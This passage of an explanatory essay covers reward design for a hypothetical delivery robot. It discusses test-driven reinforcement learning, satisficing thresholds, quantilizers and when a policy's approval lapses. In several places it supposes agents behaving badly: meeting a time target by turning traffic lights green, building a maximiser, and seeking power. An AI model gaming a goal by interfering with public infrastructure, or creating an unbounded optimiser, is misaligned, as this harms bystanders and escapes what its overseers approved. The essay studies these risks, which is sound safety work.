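2. The algorithm compares pairs of runs. The better run is the one that passes more pass-fail tests. If they pass equally many, it is the one that passes the harder test, judged by how seldom earlier runs passed it. If that doesn't separate them, the algorithm compares the indicative results, starting with the measure on which the agent has progressed least. Two runs that pass every pass-fail test tie.
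3. A neural network learns to turn the indicative results into a single return, so that better runs get higher returns.
4. A second network divides this return into rewards for individual steps, and the agent trains on those.

The agent still maximises a scalar reward, but the algorithm learns that reward from the tests, so designers don't choose its weights.

For the delivery robot, tests of at most 9 minutes and at most 4 units of energy would select the moderate speed, which takes 8.5 minutes and 3.2 units. No fixed weighting of minutes and energy could select that speed. But if the designers loosened the energy test to 12 units, moderate, normal and fast driving would all pass and tie, even though their true costs are 11.7, 11 and 16. Designers who use thresholds don't set an exchange rate between minutes and energy directly, but they still have to account for one when choosing the thresholds.

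Yu and colleagues prove a conditional guarantee for the method. If a run closer to the set of fully passing runs never gets a lower return than one further away, then training on these returns with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for unpredictable actions, gives a policy at least as close to always passing as the previous one. The policy may still never pass. Designers also can't verify the condition, because nobody knows the distances during training. The comparison rules in step 2 are a heuristic substitute for those distances.

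Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with 10 training runs per algorithm. They compared it with a standard algorithm trained on the benchmark's handwritten rewards, and built their tests from the quantities used in those rewards. The table shows average results from the extended version of *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025). The two test-driven versions differ in how they keep the learned return stable.

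| Task | Measure | Target | Handwritten reward | Tests, early stopping | Tests, gradient scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | Uprightness | At least 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Walker, standing | Height | At least 1.2 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Walker, running | Uprightness | At least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Walker, running | Height | At least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Walker, running | Speed | At least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 | 6.45 |
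| Cheetah, running | Speed | At least 10 | 9.44 | 9.56 | 9.88 |
| Quadruped, running | Uprightness | At least 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Quadruped, running | Speed | At least 5 | 3.95 | 4.00 | 4.56 |

The running walker shows the benefit most clearly. Its handwritten reward gives standing height three times the weight of uprightness, yet the robot stays upright but doesn't stand tall enough. With early stopping, the test-driven robot meets both targets at almost the same speed.

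However, none of the policies for the three running tasks is fast enough to meet its own target. (The extended version's list of tests swaps the speed targets for the cheetah and the quadruped. With a target of 5, the cheetah would pass easily.) Even a good average doesn't prove that a policy passes, because the height test requires the walker to stay above 1.2 at every time step. Yu and colleagues found that the walker's height, uprightness and speed were all less steady with the new method than with the handwritten reward.

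Their results also show a trade-off between thresholds. With a speed target of 8 metres per second, raising the uprightness requirement from 0.9 to 0.99 reduced the walker's average speed from 7.34 to 5.55. Setting the uprightness threshold slightly too high can therefore reduce the walker's speed by about a quarter, much as a wrong weight could.

### Good enough can still be extreme

A threshold determines which policies pass, but not which passing policy the agent will use. When Yu and colleagues set the walker's speed target at 2 metres per second and tried four uprightness thresholds, three of the policies ran at about 2 metres per second and the fourth ran at 3.87, which the speed test counted as equally good.

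This hardly matters in a simulator, but a more capable agent may have stranger ways to meet the threshold. Suppose a delivery robot must arrive within 9 minutes on 95% of trips and discovers how to turn traffic lights green. Driving at moderate speed and changing the lights may both meet the requirement. If the agent tries ordinary driving first and stops when something works, the result is acceptable, but the threshold doesn't specify the order of the search.

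*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a sharper form of the objection. An agent that only has to do well enough might build another agent that maximises, because maximising is often an effective way to do well enough. If any policy reaches the threshold, the highest-scoring policy reaches it too. The agent's goal therefore gives it no reason not to build a maximiser, though this doesn't prove that it would.

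Capping the reward doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing by arriving early, but raising its chance of arriving on time from 99% to 99.9% increases its expected reward, so it still has a reason to take extreme precautions against delay.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies how agents choose between a larger and a smaller set of outcomes. In one example, three outcomes are assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in each of the six possible orders, and two of the outcomes form a group. Averaged over the six orders, an agent that always picks the best outcome chooses from that group two thirds of the time, and so does an agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. The paper proves a general version of this tendency for both kinds of agent. The example shows that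 lowering the standard from "best" to "good enough" doesn't remove the tendency. It doesn't show that thresholds make agents seek more options, because a completely random choice would also favour the larger group two thirds of the time.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016, addresses this objection by specifying how the agent chooses among good options. The designers supply a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how often a human driver would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks from it at random in proportion to the base probabilities.

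If b(a) is the base probability of action a, a quantilizer takes that action with probability P(a) of at most b(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a b(a)\,c(a).$$

An agent that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The designers don't have to know what the cost is. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves higher expected utility.

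Regret is one such cost, so the bound applies to a robot with the wrong reward weights. Suppose human drivers go slowly on 40% of trips, at normal speed on 55% and fast on 5%. Their average regret is 0.65. The quantilizer ranks the speeds by the faulty proxy, whose energy weight is 0.2, so fast comes first, normal second and slow last.

| q | Slow | Normal | Fast | Average regret | Upper bound (0.65/q) |
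|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the drivers) | 40% | 55% | 5% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5 | 13 |

At q = 0.5, the quantilizer does better than both the drivers and a robot that maximises the proxy, which would always drive fast. At q = 0.05, it behaves the same way as that robot. The right q depends on how wrong the proxy is, which the designers don't know. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which also studies quantilising agents, takes the threshold as given and leaves open the question of when an agent could set its own.

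A quantilizer rarely takes actions that are very rare in its base distribution. If human drivers almost never hand control to a powerful optimiser or interfere with traffic lights, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will seldom do so either, however well those actions score. This limit gives little protection if the base distribution is itself dangerous, because the quantilizer can multiply the danger by as much as 1/q.

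Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that the method assumes teachers may forget to penalise some failures, but not mistakes they often make themselves. This assumption is doubtful for misweighting, since people may make the same poor trade-off every day. If the drivers went fast on half their trips and normally on the rest, their average regret would be 2.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would always drive fast, with a regret of 5, the maximum the bound allows.

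A base policy learned by imitation adds another risk, because it can give some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. Suppose the model was trained on 1,000 trips, none of them through a pedestrian square. A common statistical rule gives that route a probability of 1 in 1,002 on the next trip, even if the drivers would never take it. If the proxy ranks the square highly, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may go that way on almost 10% of trips. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves a related result. When the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do, keeping an agent close to it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays close to that person's behaviour.

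MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each delivery causes separate harm, the factor of 1/q still applies to the total. But suppose harm occurs only when three robots block the same exit at once. If drivers each block it 1% of the time, independently, all three block it at once one time in a million. Three quantilizers with q = 0.1 might each block it 10% of the time, so all three would block it at once one time in a thousand. This multiplies the risk by 1,000 instead of 10.

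GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* (2024), an online glossary entry, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. For a company with a delivery robot, the quantilizer may be most useful for showing that "similar to what our drivers do" is a safety argument only if the drivers are safe and the robot does behave like them.

### When approval lapses

Suppose a company has approved normal driving with a tolerance of 2 and an energy weight of 1. If energy prices change, it can recalculate the regret from its recorded minutes and energy without new tests. Normal driving stays within the tolerance, and so remains approved, at any energy weight from 0 to 2. Slow driving would lose its approval if the weight fell below 2/3.

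A policy's regret must be measured again in each new environment. In the hilly district described earlier, normal driving uses 8 units instead of 5 and costs 14, while slow driving still costs 12. The regret of normal driving therefore rises from 0 to at least 2, which uses up the whole tolerance.

If the agent becomes more capable, the company has to test the policy again, because stronger optimisation may change it. Further training, for example, made the robot with the 0.2 weight switch from normal to fast driving. Regret can also rise while behaviour stays the same. With the more efficient motor described earlier, fast driving would cost only 10, so a robot that still drove normally would have a regret of 1.

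Wider deployment can invalidate an approval even if the robot, the streets and the prices stay the same. More deliveries increase the total gain from a better weight and make it likely that a rare accident will happen, and the robots may affect people whom nobody consulted. The company can prepare for this by recording the limits of its approval, such as the software version, the district, the range of energy weights and the number of robots allowed on the road at once.
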